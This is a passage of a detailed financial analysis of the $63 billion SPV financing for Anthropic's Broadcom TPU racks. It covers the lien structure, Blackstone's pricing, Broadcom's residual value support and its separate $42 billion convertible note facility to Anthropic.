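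## Who lends: the first lien, the second lien and their price

Banks are providing the first lien debt, which is more than two thirds of the $63 billion, with Broadcom's support. The second lien lenders have no such support. Blackstone, the only one publicly named, is charging a coupon (the stated interest rate) of 10%.

### How the $63 billion divides

The amounts below are unofficial. The first lien figure comes from the Reuters article on KSL, and the second lien figures come from what people familiar with the deal told other news organisations in October.

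| Part of the financing | Approximate amount | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| First lien | $43.5 billion | Banks led by Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley |
| Second lien, committed | $9 billion | Blackstone's funds |
| Second lien, remainder | $9 billion | Other investors, names unknown |
| Unexplained | $1.5 billion | Possibly the SPV's owner |

The second lien figures first appeared in an October 2 Bloomberg report, relayed by The American Bazaar's *Broadcom lines up $60 billion financing package to fund AI chips* (2026). The plan then was for $42 billion of senior debt and $18 billion of junior debt, or $60 billion in all. The Wall Street Journal still gave roughly the same amounts after the announcement, according to 董 in *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资！博通CEO"亲自下场"，华尔街紧盯明年Q1"巨债发行*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. These amounts add up to $3 billion less than the announced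 total.

Reuters' higher figure for the first lien accounts for half the gap. The other half could be the owner's equity, which would be about $1.4 billion if its share were the same as in the June deal. Alternatively, the second lien may have grown to $19.5 billion.

Bloomberg reported that Broadcom's support is capped by reference to 72.5% of the outstanding lease amount, and $43.5 billion is exactly 72.5% of $60 billion. The leases may therefore cover $60 billion of equipment, with the other $3 billion of the financing paying for fees and for interest due before the rent starts.

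*Anthropic offers Blackstone more than 10% return* (Chang, 2026) reports that the deal, code-named Project North Star, will finance about 1.5 gigawatts of TPUs. At $60 billion, the price is $40 billion per gigawatt, compared with at most $35 billion in June. The chips are probably a newer generation, so Anthropic isn't necessarily paying more for the same computing power.

The biggest change from June is the size of the junior debt. Senior notes made up 85% of the June financing, while the first lien makes up only 69% of this one. That makes the banks safer, because a larger share of the financing takes losses before they do. But the SPV has to borrow about $18 billion, four times as much as in June, from lenders willing to rely on Anthropic without Broadcom's help.

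### Arranging, committing and holding

An arranger earns a fee for organising a loan and does not have to lend any of the money. A lender that commits makes a binding promise to supply the money when the borrower asks for it, as long as the borrower meets agreed conditions. A lender that holds the loan owns it until the borrower repays or defaults, so it collects the interest and bears any loss. One bank can do all three, or it can arrange and commit to a loan and then hold very little of it.

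Broadcom's announcement calls the three banks arrangers of the first lien, but it also describes "committed financing" from all four institutions. 董 reports that the banks underwrote the senior loans, meaning they promised the money whether or not they found other lenders. 李 reports in *创纪录AI芯片融资启动分销* that by October 5 they had started passing parts of the loans to other banks. The amount each of the three has kept is not public.

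Blackstone manages money for pension funds, insurers and other investors. The $9 billion comes from its funds, which will presumably hold much of the debt to earn the interest. Blackstone was also expected to find buyers for the rest of the second lien, which would make it an arranger as well as a lender.

The commitments matter because deliveries start only in 2027. Broadcom has to order wafers, memory and networking parts long before it delivers a rack, and Anthropic has to secure buildings and power. If the SPV had waited to find lenders until each batch arrived, a bad month in the debt market could have left Broadcom with finished racks and no buyer. The committed lenders have taken on that risk, for which they normally charge a fee. Banks have to set aside capital for money they have promised but not yet lent.

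### What the "committed portion" leaves open

If Blackstone's $9 billion is the entire "committed portion", about half of the second lien had no committed lender on October 26. Committed debt, including the first lien, would then total $52.5 billion, or 83% of the $63 billion.

The most likely way to fill the gap is the one the companies already plan, selling the remaining junior debt to other investors. The SPV's owner could also provide some of the money as equity. If neither worked, Blackstone or the banks might lend more at a higher rate, Broadcom might agree to wait for part of its payment, or the SPV might buy fewer racks.

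If the SPV draws the money in stages, it may not need the rest of the second lien until later. For example, if the banks require a 70:30 split between senior and junior debt for every batch of racks, Blackstone's $9 billion and $21 billion from the banks would pay for the first $30 billion of equipment, about half of the total. The drawing conditions are not public, however, and Blackstone might not agree to put all of its money in first.

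Buyers of the remaining debt may also want to wait, because Anthropic's finances matter far more to them than to the lenders who have Broadcom's support. 李 reports that the banks might not offer this debt until after Anthropic's IPO, when investors could study the company's accounts.

### From the August talks to the final weekend

In August, Broadcom was discussing a financing of up to $100 billion. According to The Next Web, it would have included $60 billion to $70 billion of senior debt and about $30 billion of junior debt, and might have come in stages. The October deal is smaller but has almost the same proportions. It could be the first stage of the larger plan or the most the lenders would accept.

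On September 2, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts that the company was considering "residual value guarantees" for two AI labs. SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips* (2026) quotes him as saying it "makes economic sense for Broadcom to invest in and enable these guys". By October 2 the banks were preparing to market the senior debt, and a few days later they were offering it to other banks.

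Borrowing for AI projects was getting harder by then. In mid-October, *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) described lenders as skittish about debt for another Anthropic-backed project, in Norway. That debt came with high interest rates and a credit-rating provision. Companies had raised more than $455 billion for AI worldwide in 2026, according to the Bloomberg figures that 董 cites, and many banks had not yet sold the loans they had already promised. Some were selling loans at a discount to make room for new ones. A banker at Rothschild & Co, quoted by The American Bazaar, called the financing boom "quite a concentrated bet right now on two companies".

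The Wall Street Journal reported that some of the banks in the October deal considered leaving. Interest rates had risen in the preceding weeks and AI debt looked riskier, so these banks thought they were no longer paid enough for the risk. Tan talked with bank executives over the last weekend before the announcement. The banks stayed after he agreed to higher interest rates on the loans and a stronger promise to cover losses.

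The account comes from unnamed people, who may have made Tan's concessions sound more dramatic than they were. But it fits the other evidence from October, including the price Blackstone obtained. Morgan Stanley had its own reason to stay, since it was one of the banks working on Anthropic's IPO.

Apollo may have stayed out for a similar reason. It led the June deal, and The Wall Street Journal reported that Apollo had still not sold some of that debt to other investors. Apollo's spokesperson denied this and said the firm had sold all the debt it planned to. Neither account establishes why Apollo stayed out, but a firm with a lot of Anthropic-related debt would have good reason to be cautious about adding more.

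### What the debt costs

Blackstone's is the only October interest rate that has become public. Its funds receive a 10% coupon, a discount on the purchase price and other fees, according to the Financial Times report relayed by 张 in *AI融资成本攀升*. Their total return is therefore above 10%. The report came out about a week before the final weekend of talks, so the terms might have changed again before the deal closed.

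The size of the discount isn't public. In June, buyers paid 98 to 99 cents on the dollar for the junior notes, which carried 8.5% interest, according to 鲍's *AI天量募资不断！华尔街“大秀财技”，投资者热情响应*. If Blackstone also paid 98 cents, and the SPV repaid the debt in equal annual payments over five years, Blackstone would earn about 10.8% a year before other fees. Five years is a reasonable assumption, because Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic offers Blackstone double-digit yield on chip financing* reports that five years of Anthropic's lease payments back the debt.

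Companies with credit similar to Anthropic's were paying about 7% on ordinary bonds, 3 points less than Blackstone's coupon. The rating agency KBRA had rated Anthropic BB+, one step below the investment grade that the most cautious investors require. KBRA based that rating on selected company data, according to EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating* (2026). Anthropic had $112.4 billion of cash at the end of June 2026, so it looks unlikely to miss a payment soon. But its lease commitments were almost three times that amount and run for years.

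The 3-point gap probably reflects the deal at least as much as Anthropic's credit. Blackstone committed a very large amount early, and it can't easily resell the debt until the SPV draws the money. It also ranks behind $43.5 billion of other debt secured on chips that lose value quickly. An ordinary bond with the same rating has few of these problems. As 张 notes, investors who buy the other half of the second lien later may accept a lower rate than Blackstone's, because early lenders usually get a premium for making the rest of a deal possible.

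Blackstone initially told its investors that Anthropic would probably get an investment-grade rating after its IPO, which would make debt with a 10% coupon more valuable. By the end of October, it was telling them that the rating could stay below investment grade, according to EconoTimes' *FT: Blackstone Says Anthropic Could Get Below-Investment-Grade Rating After IPO* (2026). That makes the remaining second lien debt harder to sell at a lower rate. It also makes it less likely that the SPV could soon refinance the debt at a lower rate, if the terms allow early repayment at all.

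The rate on the first lien is unknown, both before and after Tan's concession. The large class of senior notes paid 5.75% in June. The October rate could well be higher, given the rise in market rates and the banks' complaints. It is almost certainly far below 10%, because the banks have the first claim on the racks and the support of Broadcom, which is rated A-.

### Who pays the interest

Anthropic pays the interest through its rent, so the Financial Times described Anthropic, rather than the SPV or Broadcom, as offering the yield to Blackstone. Tan thus seems to have settled the banks' complaint partly with Anthropic's money. Broadcom might have compensated Anthropic with a lower price for the racks, but there is no report that it did. Anthropic can also borrow from Broadcom to pay some of its rent, but that would only postpone the cost.

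The higher rates add a lot of interest in dollars but raise the rent only slightly. Blackstone's coupon on $9 billion is $900 million a year once the SPV has drawn it all, $135 million more than at the June rate. The earlier rent illustration used June prices, with an average interest rate of 6.6% and rent of $15.2 billion a year. At 10% on all $19.5 billion ranking behind the first lien and 5.75% on the first lien, the average rises to 7.1% and the rent to $15.4 billion. Each additional percentage point on the first lien would add roughly $0.3 billion a year to the rent.

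### Selling the loans on

The banks plan to sell about half of their loans to bond investors. Bloomberg put the amount at about $21 billion and The Wall Street Journal at about $22 billion, according to 董. The sale could come as early as the first quarter of 2027, and the bonds would probably run for about five years, with the SPV repaying principal during that time. The buyers would mostly be institutions that want investment-grade debt. Broadcom's support should make the bonds eligible for them, as it did for the senior notes in June.

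In July, banks including Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were trading part of the June deal's senior debt at 100 to 100.5 cents on the dollar, according to 金融界's *博通(AVGO.US)创纪录350亿美元AI融资落地！华尔街大行入场，史上最大私募信贷资产开售* (2026). At that price, they could sell without a loss. Once the SPV had drawn some of the money, that part of the debt could also trade in the 144A market, where large institutions buy securities not registered with the SEC for public sale. Investors expect the October second lien debt to reach the same market in 2027.

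This time the banks have to wait longer, and they have promised a cap on the loans' interest rate. If market rates rise above the cap before the sale, investors will pay less than face value for the bonds. Suppose the cap is 6% and investors want 7%. Bonds that repay in equal annual payments over five years would sell for about 97 cents on the dollar, and the banks would lose about $560 million on $21 billion, though their fees would cover some of the loss.

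The banks could also keep the loans instead of selling at a loss. They would still collect interest and principal, and Broadcom's support would limit their losses if Anthropic defaulted. The main drawback is that the loans would take up room on their balance sheets that they would otherwise use for new lending. Anthropic should get its racks either way, because the banks have already committed the money. But the next borrower, which could easily be another SPV buying Broadcom's chips, would find it harder to borrow.

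Demand for riskier AI debt is already showing signs of weakness. Morgan Stanley was struggling to sell about $300 million of bonds for a Kansas City data center run by Lambda, an AI cloud company, even after roughly doubling the yield. Those bonds don't have Broadcom's support, so they are a poor guide to demand for the first lien. They are more relevant to the unsold half of the second lien, although Anthropic is much larger than Lambda.

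As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public reports of a bond sale, new second lien investors or changes to the interest rates since the announcement. The bond sale was not due until 2027, so its absence is not a sign that the plan has failed.

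## What Broadcom guarantees

Broadcom's maximum payment under its residual value support is probably about $43.5 billion, the reported size of the first lien debt. That is one and a half times its $29 billion maximum in the June deal.

### The announced terms and the October 27 filing

In a single sentence of the October announcement, Broadcom promised the SPV support equal in size to the first lien debt. Broadcom did not announce what would oblige it to pay, how long the support lasts, whether the amount falls as the SPV repays the banks, or what rights it would have over the racks.

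Broadcom's October 27 report to the SEC is the most likely place to find these terms. A company that lists Item 2.03 for an off-balance-sheet arrangement has to briefly describe the obligation, including the events that could make it payable, the maximum payment and any right to recover money from others. The excerpt of the filing that AiSeek summarised contains none of these details, and press reports include only fragments. Broadcom's financial year ended at the start of November, so its annual report, which it normally files in December, should also cover the support.

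김 (2026), in *브로드컴 ② 430억달러 보증 부담에도 월가 "위험 제한적, 상승 여력 크다*, reports that Broadcom would bear the loss if the hardware lost value faster than expected or if the lease fell through. Bloomberg reports that the cap depends on 72.5% of the outstanding lease amount. The June deal suggests what the unreported terms might be.

| Term | Announced or reported for October | Likely answer, judging by June |
|---|---|---|
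| Maximum | Equal to the first lien, reportedly $43.5 billion | The same |
| Trigger | A fall in the hardware's value, or a failed lease | A default by Anthropic |
| Duration | Not reported | Five years for each batch of racks |
| Change over time | Cap tied to the outstanding lease amount | Rises with deliveries, falls as Anthropic pays rent |
| Rights over the racks | Not reported | Taking over the lease, or having the racks sold |

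If the support lasts as long as the leases, it would end in 2032 for the first batches and later for the rest. Broadcom's maximum would fall well before then. If the SPV borrowed the whole first lien on one day and repaid it in five equal annual payments at 5.75% interest, the maximum would drop from $43.5 billion to $35.7 billion after one year, $27.5 billion after two and $18.9 billion after three.

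The word "or" in 김's account of the trigger could matter a great deal, because residual value guarantees in ordinary leasing often apply when a lease ends normally. If the October support works that way, Broadcom might have to pay even if Anthropic never missed a payment. For example, if the SPV still owed the banks $8 billion when the leases ended and the racks sold for $5 billion, Broadcom would owe $3 billion. But a default is the more important case, because the banks reportedly expect the SPV to repay principal throughout the five years, so there may be little senior debt left when the leases end.

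### Two ways to calculate the payment

The announcement can be read in two ways on what Broadcom would owe after a default. In the first reading, Broadcom covers whatever the first lien lenders are still owed after the racks are sold, up to the original size of their loan. In the second, Broadcom covers a fixed percentage of the outstanding lease amount, minus the sale price. The second reading resembles the approximate formula for June.

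The two give the same answer if the SPV repays both layers of debt at the same pace. They differ if it repays the banks first. Suppose the leases originally cover $60 billion of equipment, $40 billion of that is outstanding when Anthropic defaults, and the racks sell for $15 billion:

- If the SPV has repaid both layers in proportion, it owes the banks 72.5% of $40 billion, or $29 billion. Broadcom pays $14 billion on either reading.
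- If all the repayments so far have gone to the banks, it owes them only $23.5 billion. Broadcom pays $8.5 billion on the first reading but still $14 billion on the second.

In the last case Broadcom would pay $5.5 billion more than the banks need. Because the support goes "to the SPV", the extra money could go to the second lien lenders. The contracts probably prevent this, for instance by limiting the payment to what the first lien lenders are owed, since Broadcom would have no reason to insure Blackstone.

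The announcement and the press reports don't settle which reading is correct. Bloomberg's 72.5% figure favours the second, while the announcement's reference to the first lien fits both. It is unclear whether Bloomberg's figure reflects the stronger promise Tan reportedly agreed to during the last weekend of talks.

### How it differs from guaranteeing the rent

Broadcom's support covers at most about $43.5 billion, much less than an unconditional guarantee of Anthropic's rent would. In the earlier illustration, that rent came to $76 billion over five years, including interest and the money that repays the second lien.

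The timing would also differ. If Anthropic missed one quarterly payment of $3.8 billion, a company that had guaranteed the rent would have to pay right away, even if Anthropic later recovered. Under pure residual value support, Broadcom would probably owe nothing until a sale left a shortfall.

The lenders might therefore have to wait to be repaid, because selling more than a gigawatt of used racks could take months. Interest on $43.5 billion at 6% is about $220 million a month, and there is no public information on whether the support covers interest that builds up during a sale. Bond investors will want to know, since they usually care about being paid on time as well as in full.

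In June, Broadcom described its backstop as covering "the customer's lease obligations", which is closer to a rent guarantee. The new phrase in October could mean a narrower promise or the same promise in different words. A narrower promise would be surprising, because the banks reportedly pushed hard for more protection.

If Broadcom again has the right to take over the lease, it could choose to pay the rent itself, which would make its support much like a rent guarantee. It would do so if it expected to find another user for the racks, or if the market were so weak that a quick sale would cost it more than paying the rent.

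### Why the second lien is not covered

The second lien lenders have no direct protection because Broadcom's support equals only the first lien debt, and money reaching the SPV would normally repay the first lien lenders first. This is a large part of why Blackstone's coupon is 10%.

They could still gain if Broadcom took over the lease, as the B investors could in the June deal. Broadcom would also want a good price in a sale, because every extra dollar would reduce its payment. But once the price is high enough to repay the first lien, only the second lien lenders and the SPV's owner gain from a higher one, and Broadcom might prefer a faster sale. The banks would have even less reason to wait for a higher price, since Broadcom makes up their shortfall either way. Control over the timing of a sale could be worth billions of dollars to the second lien lenders.

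Broadcom could also compete with them for repayment after paying on its guarantee. A guarantor that repays a lender can usually take over that lender's rights. The SPV would still have a claim against Anthropic for unpaid rent, and Anthropic might eventually pay some of it, even in bankruptcy. If Broadcom took over the banks' first claim on that money, it could recover its payment before Blackstone received anything. The October contracts may rank these claims differently, and the ranking is one of the more important terms still undisclosed.

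### Why the seller offers it

Broadcom's obvious reason for providing the support is to make the sale. Its semiconductor business earned $9.3 billion of operating profit on $15.0 billion of revenue in the quarter to May 3, a margin of 62%, according to the segment figures in its quarterly report. Complete racks probably have a lower margin, because they include memory and other parts bought from suppliers. At half that margin, $60 billion of equipment would bring in about $19 billion of profit. If Broadcom saw a one in ten chance of a default that cost it $20 billion, its expected loss from the support would be $2 billion.

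This comparison makes the deal look somewhat better than it is. If chips are scarce, Broadcom might have sold the same capacity to a buyer who could pay without help, and then the support earned it much less than $19 billion. Shareholders would also take little comfort from an average if the bad outcome came during a slump in AI spending.

But Broadcom probably couldn't have made a simple cash sale to Anthropic. In the same report, it told shareholders that its largest customers had been demanding more, such as to lease chips instead of buying them, or to have Broadcom buy complete racks and lease them out. It also warned that some AI customers might be unable to pay for the equipment they need. Broadcom's top five end customers account for about 45% of its revenue, so it can't easily refuse them.

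Broadcom is also taking less risk than it would as the landlord, because the SPV's junior investors lose their money in a default before Broadcom has to pay anything. As the landlord, Broadcom would bear the first losses itself.

The support also makes the senior debt cheaper. Each percentage point off the first lien rate saves $435 million a year while the debt is fully drawn. Anthropic gets most of this directly, through lower rent. Broadcom benefits if the saving lets Anthropic lease more racks. The SPV may also pay Broadcom a fee for the support, though the companies haven't disclosed one.

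Finally, Broadcom may believe that its chips will hold their value better than lenders expect. In the October announcement, Tan said the deal reflected "our strong conviction in the AI ecosystem". Broadcom's willingness to bear the loss is more informative than Tan's statement, because it knows more than any bank about how long its racks last and what will replace them. But Broadcom is also helping to develop those replacements. A much better TPU in 2029 would help its sales even as it lowered the resale price of the racks it has supported, and Broadcom's commercial interest would almost certainly favour selling the new chip.

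### How the support appears in Broadcom's accounts

US accounting rules generally require a company that makes a guarantee to record a liability at that time equal to the guarantee's fair value, which is roughly what an independent company would charge for the same promise. This is usually far below the maximum payment, because most guarantees never lead to a payment. The guarantor must also disclose the maximum, what would trigger a payment, and any assets or claims from which it could recover the money.

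Duprey (2026), in *Wall Street's New $63 Billion AI Deal Reveals a Risk*, describes the deal as putting a price on AI hardware risk. Neither the first lien rate nor any fee for Broadcom is public, so that price is not yet known, but the interest saved gives a rough idea of it. If the SPV repays the first lien over five years, as in the example above, each percentage point that Broadcom's support takes off the interest rate is worth about $1.2 billion in today's money. A saving of 2 points, chosen only for illustration, would put the fair value of the support at about $2.4 billion.

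The guarantee could reduce the revenue Broadcom reports from the sale. Unless the SPV pays for the guarantee separately, part of the price of the racks is payment for it. On $60 billion of equipment, Broadcom would then record $57.6 billion of revenue as it delivered the racks and a $2.4 billion liability. If Anthropic kept paying, Broadcom would recognize the liability as income over the following years as its risk declined. If a default became likely, Broadcom would have to increase the liability and report a loss, perhaps long before anyone resold a rack.

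A right or duty to buy the racks back could have a much bigger effect on Broadcom's revenue. Accounting rules often treat a sale with a buyback arrangement as a lease or a loan, so Broadcom might have to spread the revenue over several years or not count it at all. A promise to cover a shortfall in the resale price doesn't normally have this result, because the buyer still controls the equipment. Broadcom therefore has a reason to prefer the June deal's remedies, which let it take over the lease or have the racks sold, to an option to buy the racks itself.

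The June disclosure does not show which fair value Broadcom uses. Broadcom gave the $29 billion maximum in a note on events after the end of the quarter, before it had recorded the backstop in its accounts.

### What the rating agencies think

S&P Global, one of the main credit rating agencies, regards the June backstop as a debt-like obligation, even though Broadcom has borrowed nothing. Agencies often add such obligations to a company's debt when they judge whether it can repay what it owes.

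The effect depends heavily on how much the agencies add. Broadcom had $66.7 billion of its own debt in May, and its operations generated $18.8 billion of cash in the half year to that date. At that pace, its debt equals about 1.8 years of operating cash flow. Adding the maximum under both deals, $72.5 billion, would raise that to 3.7 years. An agency could reasonably add much less, because the June exposure should already be shrinking by the time all the October equipment is in place, and used racks would presumably be worth something.

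Moody's, another agency, called Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies. But it warned that the risk would grow if Broadcom did several such deals in a short period to meet AI labs' funding needs, according to the Reuters report on KSL. Reuters published the report on the day of the October announcement but didn't date Moody's comment, which may have been about the June deal. The report mentions no new rating decision.

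Either way, the warning closely fits the October deal, which came less than five months after the June deal and depends on the same tenant. One default by Anthropic could trigger both guarantees, whereas guarantees for unrelated customers would probably not all fall due together. Broadcom's cash in May plus its unused $7.5 billion bank credit line would cover little more than a third of the two guarantees' combined maximum, so Broadcom would have to raise more money if claims on both came close to their limits.

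A lower rating for Broadcom would also hurt the lenders it supports. Its A- rating is three steps above the bottom of investment grade, so it could fall somewhat and still be investment grade. But the first-lien debt appeals to cautious investors largely because of Broadcom's credit, and each new guarantee weakens that credit a little. If Broadcom keeps adding guarantees, new ones will eventually lower interest rates by less than earlier ones did.

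Stock analysts seem less concerned. 김 reports that Wall Street considers the risk limited and the potential gain large. D.A. Davidson upgraded Broadcom to a buy after the announcement, and the shares rose more than 3% before the market opened, according to CNBC reporting summarised by AiSeek. Anthropic's prospectus came out the same day as the financing, so the rise may have had little to do with Broadcom's support. Shareholders also stand to gain from higher sales, unlike bondholders and rating agencies.

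### How large the guarantees could become

Bank of America's analysts have projected $370 billion of senior debt by mid-2029, about five times the senior debt in the June and October deals combined. If Broadcom supported all of it, its commitments would equal almost ten years of its current operating cash flow. The amount outstanding at any time could be smaller, because the borrowers would be repaying earlier loans while taking out new ones.

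The $370 billion projection is large but consistent with the companies' plans. The October deal has about $29 billion of senior debt per gigawatt. At that ratio, $370 billion would finance nearly 13 gigawatts, well short of the 20 gigawatts that Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone hope to enable through 2028. Reaching $370 billion would require lenders to keep accepting Broadcom's support on similar terms, and some of the October banks reportedly considered leaving over a much smaller sum.

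Bank of America is also one of the three banks arranging the October loan. Banks are supposed to keep their analysts separate from their dealmakers, but Bank of America earns fees from this kind of lending and would benefit if investors came to see it as a large, established market.

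## Broadcom's separate agreement to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion

Besides supporting the SPV's debt, Broadcom has agreed to lend to Anthropic itself. Under the note facility, in force since March 31, 2026, Anthropic can cover rent on leased chips by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that can be turned into Anthropic shares. This is separate from the $63 billion financing, in which the October lenders are paying for the equipment itself.

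### How the notes work

Anthropic can give Broadcom a note instead of paying the quarterly fee on its equipment lease in cash. It can't use the loan for salaries, electricity or another supplier's chips. Broadcom goes without rent on racks it has already paid to make, but doesn't have to give Anthropic any cash. At the full $42 billion, the unpaid rent would be slightly more than the cash Broadcom's operations generate in a year at the pace of early 2026.

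Notes issued in normal conditions carry 9% annual interest, according to Rijo, and those issued during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period" carry 13%. Broadcom adds the interest to the amount owed every quarter instead of collecting it in cash, so Anthropic owes interest on the interest. A $1 billion note at 9% would grow to $1.09 billion after one year and $1.56 billion after five. At 13%, it would reach $1.90 billion after five years. The five-year period is illustrative and is not the notes' maturity.

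Reuters calculated in its article on KSL that the facility could cover about a third of Anthropic's $125.2 billion lease commitment. If Anthropic owed that rent evenly over five years, $42 billion would pay for about 20 months.

The notes' interest rate is high for debt that can be converted into shares. Lenders usually accept a lower rate on convertible notes than on ordinary bonds because they may profit if the shares rise. Yet companies with credit similar to Anthropic's were paying about 7% on ordinary bonds in October. The rate may be high because Broadcom set it in March, when Anthropic was much smaller and its shares weren't publicly traded. Broadcom may also have set it high so that Anthropic would borrow only if it had few other options.

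The agreement lets Broadcom designate a financing partner, which would presumably buy the notes in Broadcom's place. Broadcom would then receive its rent in cash, and the partner would bear the risk that Anthropic might not repay. Broadcom might have to promise to cover some of the partner's losses to get a good price, as it did for the SPV's banks.

Broadcom probably offered the facility to help sell its chips, which is also why it is supporting the SPV's debt. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told Reuters that Nvidia was committing a massive amount of its balance sheet and that Broadcom was "having to follow suit".

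### What conversion would mean

Anthropic blacked out several conversion prices in the financing agreements it filed, so it is uncertain how many shares Broadcom could receive. The stake would probably be small if the notes converted near the current share price. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). At that price, $42 billion of notes would convert into about 2% of the company. At the $83 offering price, they would convert into nearly 3%. Accumulated interest could increase the stake.

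Conversion would probably give Broadcom little influence over Anthropic. Anthropic has a class of non-voting shares, Class N, held mainly by "strategic business partners", a description that would fit Broadcom, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Even if Broadcom received voting shares, the founders' holding company could outvote it on most matters put to shareholders, with 50.1% of the votes.

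Broadcom's risk also depends on who can decide to convert the debt into shares. If Broadcom decides, it would normally convert only when the shares were worth more than the debt, and would stay a creditor if Anthropic got into trouble. If Anthropic could force a conversion, Broadcom might be paid for its chips in shares, perhaps after the share price had fallen. Giving the lender the choice is more common and would protect Broadcom better.

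### No notes yet

Anthropic said in its prospectus that it didn't expect to sell any notes before completing its IPO. It also had little to spend the proceeds on before then, since the new capacity from Broadcom starts only in 2027.

Anthropic's IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, and trading began on Nasdaq on November 19, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Most of the money should have gone to Anthropic, which was due to sell about 97% of the shares in the offering, with existing shareholders selling the rest. As of early December, there appear to be no reports of Anthropic issuing a note to Broadcom.

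Anthropic has little reason to issue one soon. It had $112.4 billion of cash at the end of June, before the IPO, so it could easily pay its rent without borrowing at 9%. Its position could be very different in 2028, when much more of its leased capacity should be running. Until then, the facility is mainly insurance against running short of cash.

### Amazon's convertible notes are a different debt

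Anthropic's third-quarter results included a large accounting charge on convertible notes, but Amazon held every Anthropic note outstanding on September 30, according to *Adding it Up*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026). Anthropic valued the notes at $130.5 billion, while Amazon valued them at $146.2 billion.

*Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon's notes convert into a fixed number of shares, about 1.84 billion. Each $1 rise in the share price therefore adds roughly $1.84 billion to the notes' value. Anthropic records the notes as a liability at their estimated market value, so it reports a loss when its share price rises. These non-cash losses totaled $94.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

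Broadcom's notes can't have contributed to the charge, because none existed. If Anthropic issues some, they could have a similar effect on its accounts, depending on the conversion terms and the accounting method. But the facility is limited to $42 billion, less than a third of what Amazon's notes were already worth in September.

### The restricted account and the default clauses

Anthropic deposited cash in the restricted account for Broadcom within weeks of the lending agreement taking effect. Reuters did not report how much Anthropic deposited or what would require it to add more.

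The account resembles a tenant's security deposit. Anthropic still owns the cash but can't spend it freely, and Broadcom could presumably take it if Anthropic broke its promises. There were no notes to secure in April or for months afterwards, so the deposit probably protected Broadcom at first against other losses, such as Anthropic backing out after Broadcom had ordered parts for its racks.

A duty to add cash can be dangerous for a company. Such clauses often apply when the company's credit weakens or it misses a financial target, which is when it has the least cash to spare. If Anthropic's clause works this way, Anthropic could have to give Broadcom more money in the same months that it is considering paying rent with notes.

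The default clauses create a similar problem. A default that made Anthropic's rent due at once could also limit its use of the facility to pay that rent. In the earlier rent illustration, $45.6 billion would be due after a default, which is more than the whole facility. The notes are also meant for quarterly fees, so they might not cover a lump sum.

Anthropic therefore needs to use the facility before it defaults. If it expects to be short of cash next quarter, it can pay with a note and keep the lease in good standing, but it may lose that option once it misses a payment. Companies with bank credit lines face the same incentive, which is why many borrow early in a crisis. A large issue of notes to Broadcom could be an early sign of trouble, though Anthropic might also issue notes to save cash for research.

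The 13% rate would have no purpose if every breach closed the facility, so Anthropic probably pays more for notes after a less serious breach and loses access after a serious one.

### The conflict of interest

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Broadcom's role as both hardware supplier and financing partner creates "potential conflicts of interest" that might affect Anthropic's access to computing power. It also warned that Broadcom's decisions on pricing and hardware could leave Anthropic without enough capacity. Broadcom did not comment on the warning when Reuters asked.

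The conflict is easiest to see in a chip shortage. Suppose Anthropic plans to pay its next year of rent with notes, and OpenAI, another Broadcom customer, offers cash for the same racks. A supplier that hadn't lent to Anthropic would care mainly about price and its contracts, but Broadcom would also have to consider whether to lend Anthropic more. It might delay deliveries, or ask for better terms on the notes in exchange for delivering on time. The supply contract may prohibit this, but it can be hard to prove that a delay is deliberate when every chipmaker is short of parts.

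Broadcom's exposure also gives it a strong reason to keep supplying Anthropic with chips, because without them Anthropic can't earn the revenue to pay rent or repay notes. Withholding chips would badly hurt Broadcom's own sales too. Reuters reports that Anthropic should become Broadcom's largest customer for computing chips in 2027. Broadcom projects about $115 billion of revenue from AI semiconductors in its 2027 financial year, and the October equipment alone, at about $60 billion, would be more than half of that if Broadcom delivered it all in time.

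The conflict is probably most serious once Anthropic is in difficulty. Broadcom would then know a great deal about Anthropic's finances, control much of its future supply and have a say in whether it could keep borrowing. Broadcom could press for repayment or more cash in the restricted account even if using the money elsewhere would help Anthropic recover. Anthropic's best protection is its other suppliers, although it would struggle to replace several gigawatts quickly.

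Investors may not find all these dealings in one place. Cape Fear Advisors points out that the related-party sections of Anthropic's prospectus are based on holdings of voting shares, so they leave out the company's largest supplier-investors. They might also leave out Broadcom if its notes converted into Class N shares.

### The two arrangements compared

| | October deal | Note facility |
|---|---|---|
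| Amount | $63 billion | Up to $42 billion |
| Borrower | The SPV | Anthropic |
| Lender | Banks, Blackstone and probably other investors | Broadcom, or a financing partner it designates |
| Security | The equipment and Anthropic's rent, plus Broadcom's support for the first lien | Cash in a restricted account, amount not reported |
| Purpose | Buying equipment to lease to Anthropic | Covering fees that Anthropic's subsidiary owes Broadcom under a lease |
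| What triggers Broadcom's obligation | Probably a default by Anthropic, followed by a sale of the racks that doesn't repay the first lien | Anthropic's decision to pay a fee with a note |
| Status | Announced October 26, deliveries due from 2027 | In force since March 31, no notes outstanding on September 30 |

The most important difference for Broadcom is what triggers its obligations. It should owe nothing under the October deal as long as Anthropic pays its rent, but under the note facility it can end up lending Anthropic tens of billions of dollars even if Anthropic has never missed a payment.

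The sum of the two amounts, $105 billion, is not a useful measure of Anthropic's funding. The $63 billion pays for the equipment once. Notes under the $42 billion agreement would change only when Anthropic paid for using equipment and whom it owed until then.

### Whether notes can pay the SPV's rent

It has not been confirmed that Anthropic can use the notes to pay rent on the SPV's equipment. As Rijo describes the agreement, the notes cover only fees owed to Broadcom. According to the October announcement, the SPV owns the equipment, so the rent should go to the SPV rather than Broadcom. The lending agreement also took effect almost seven months before the companies announced the SPV.

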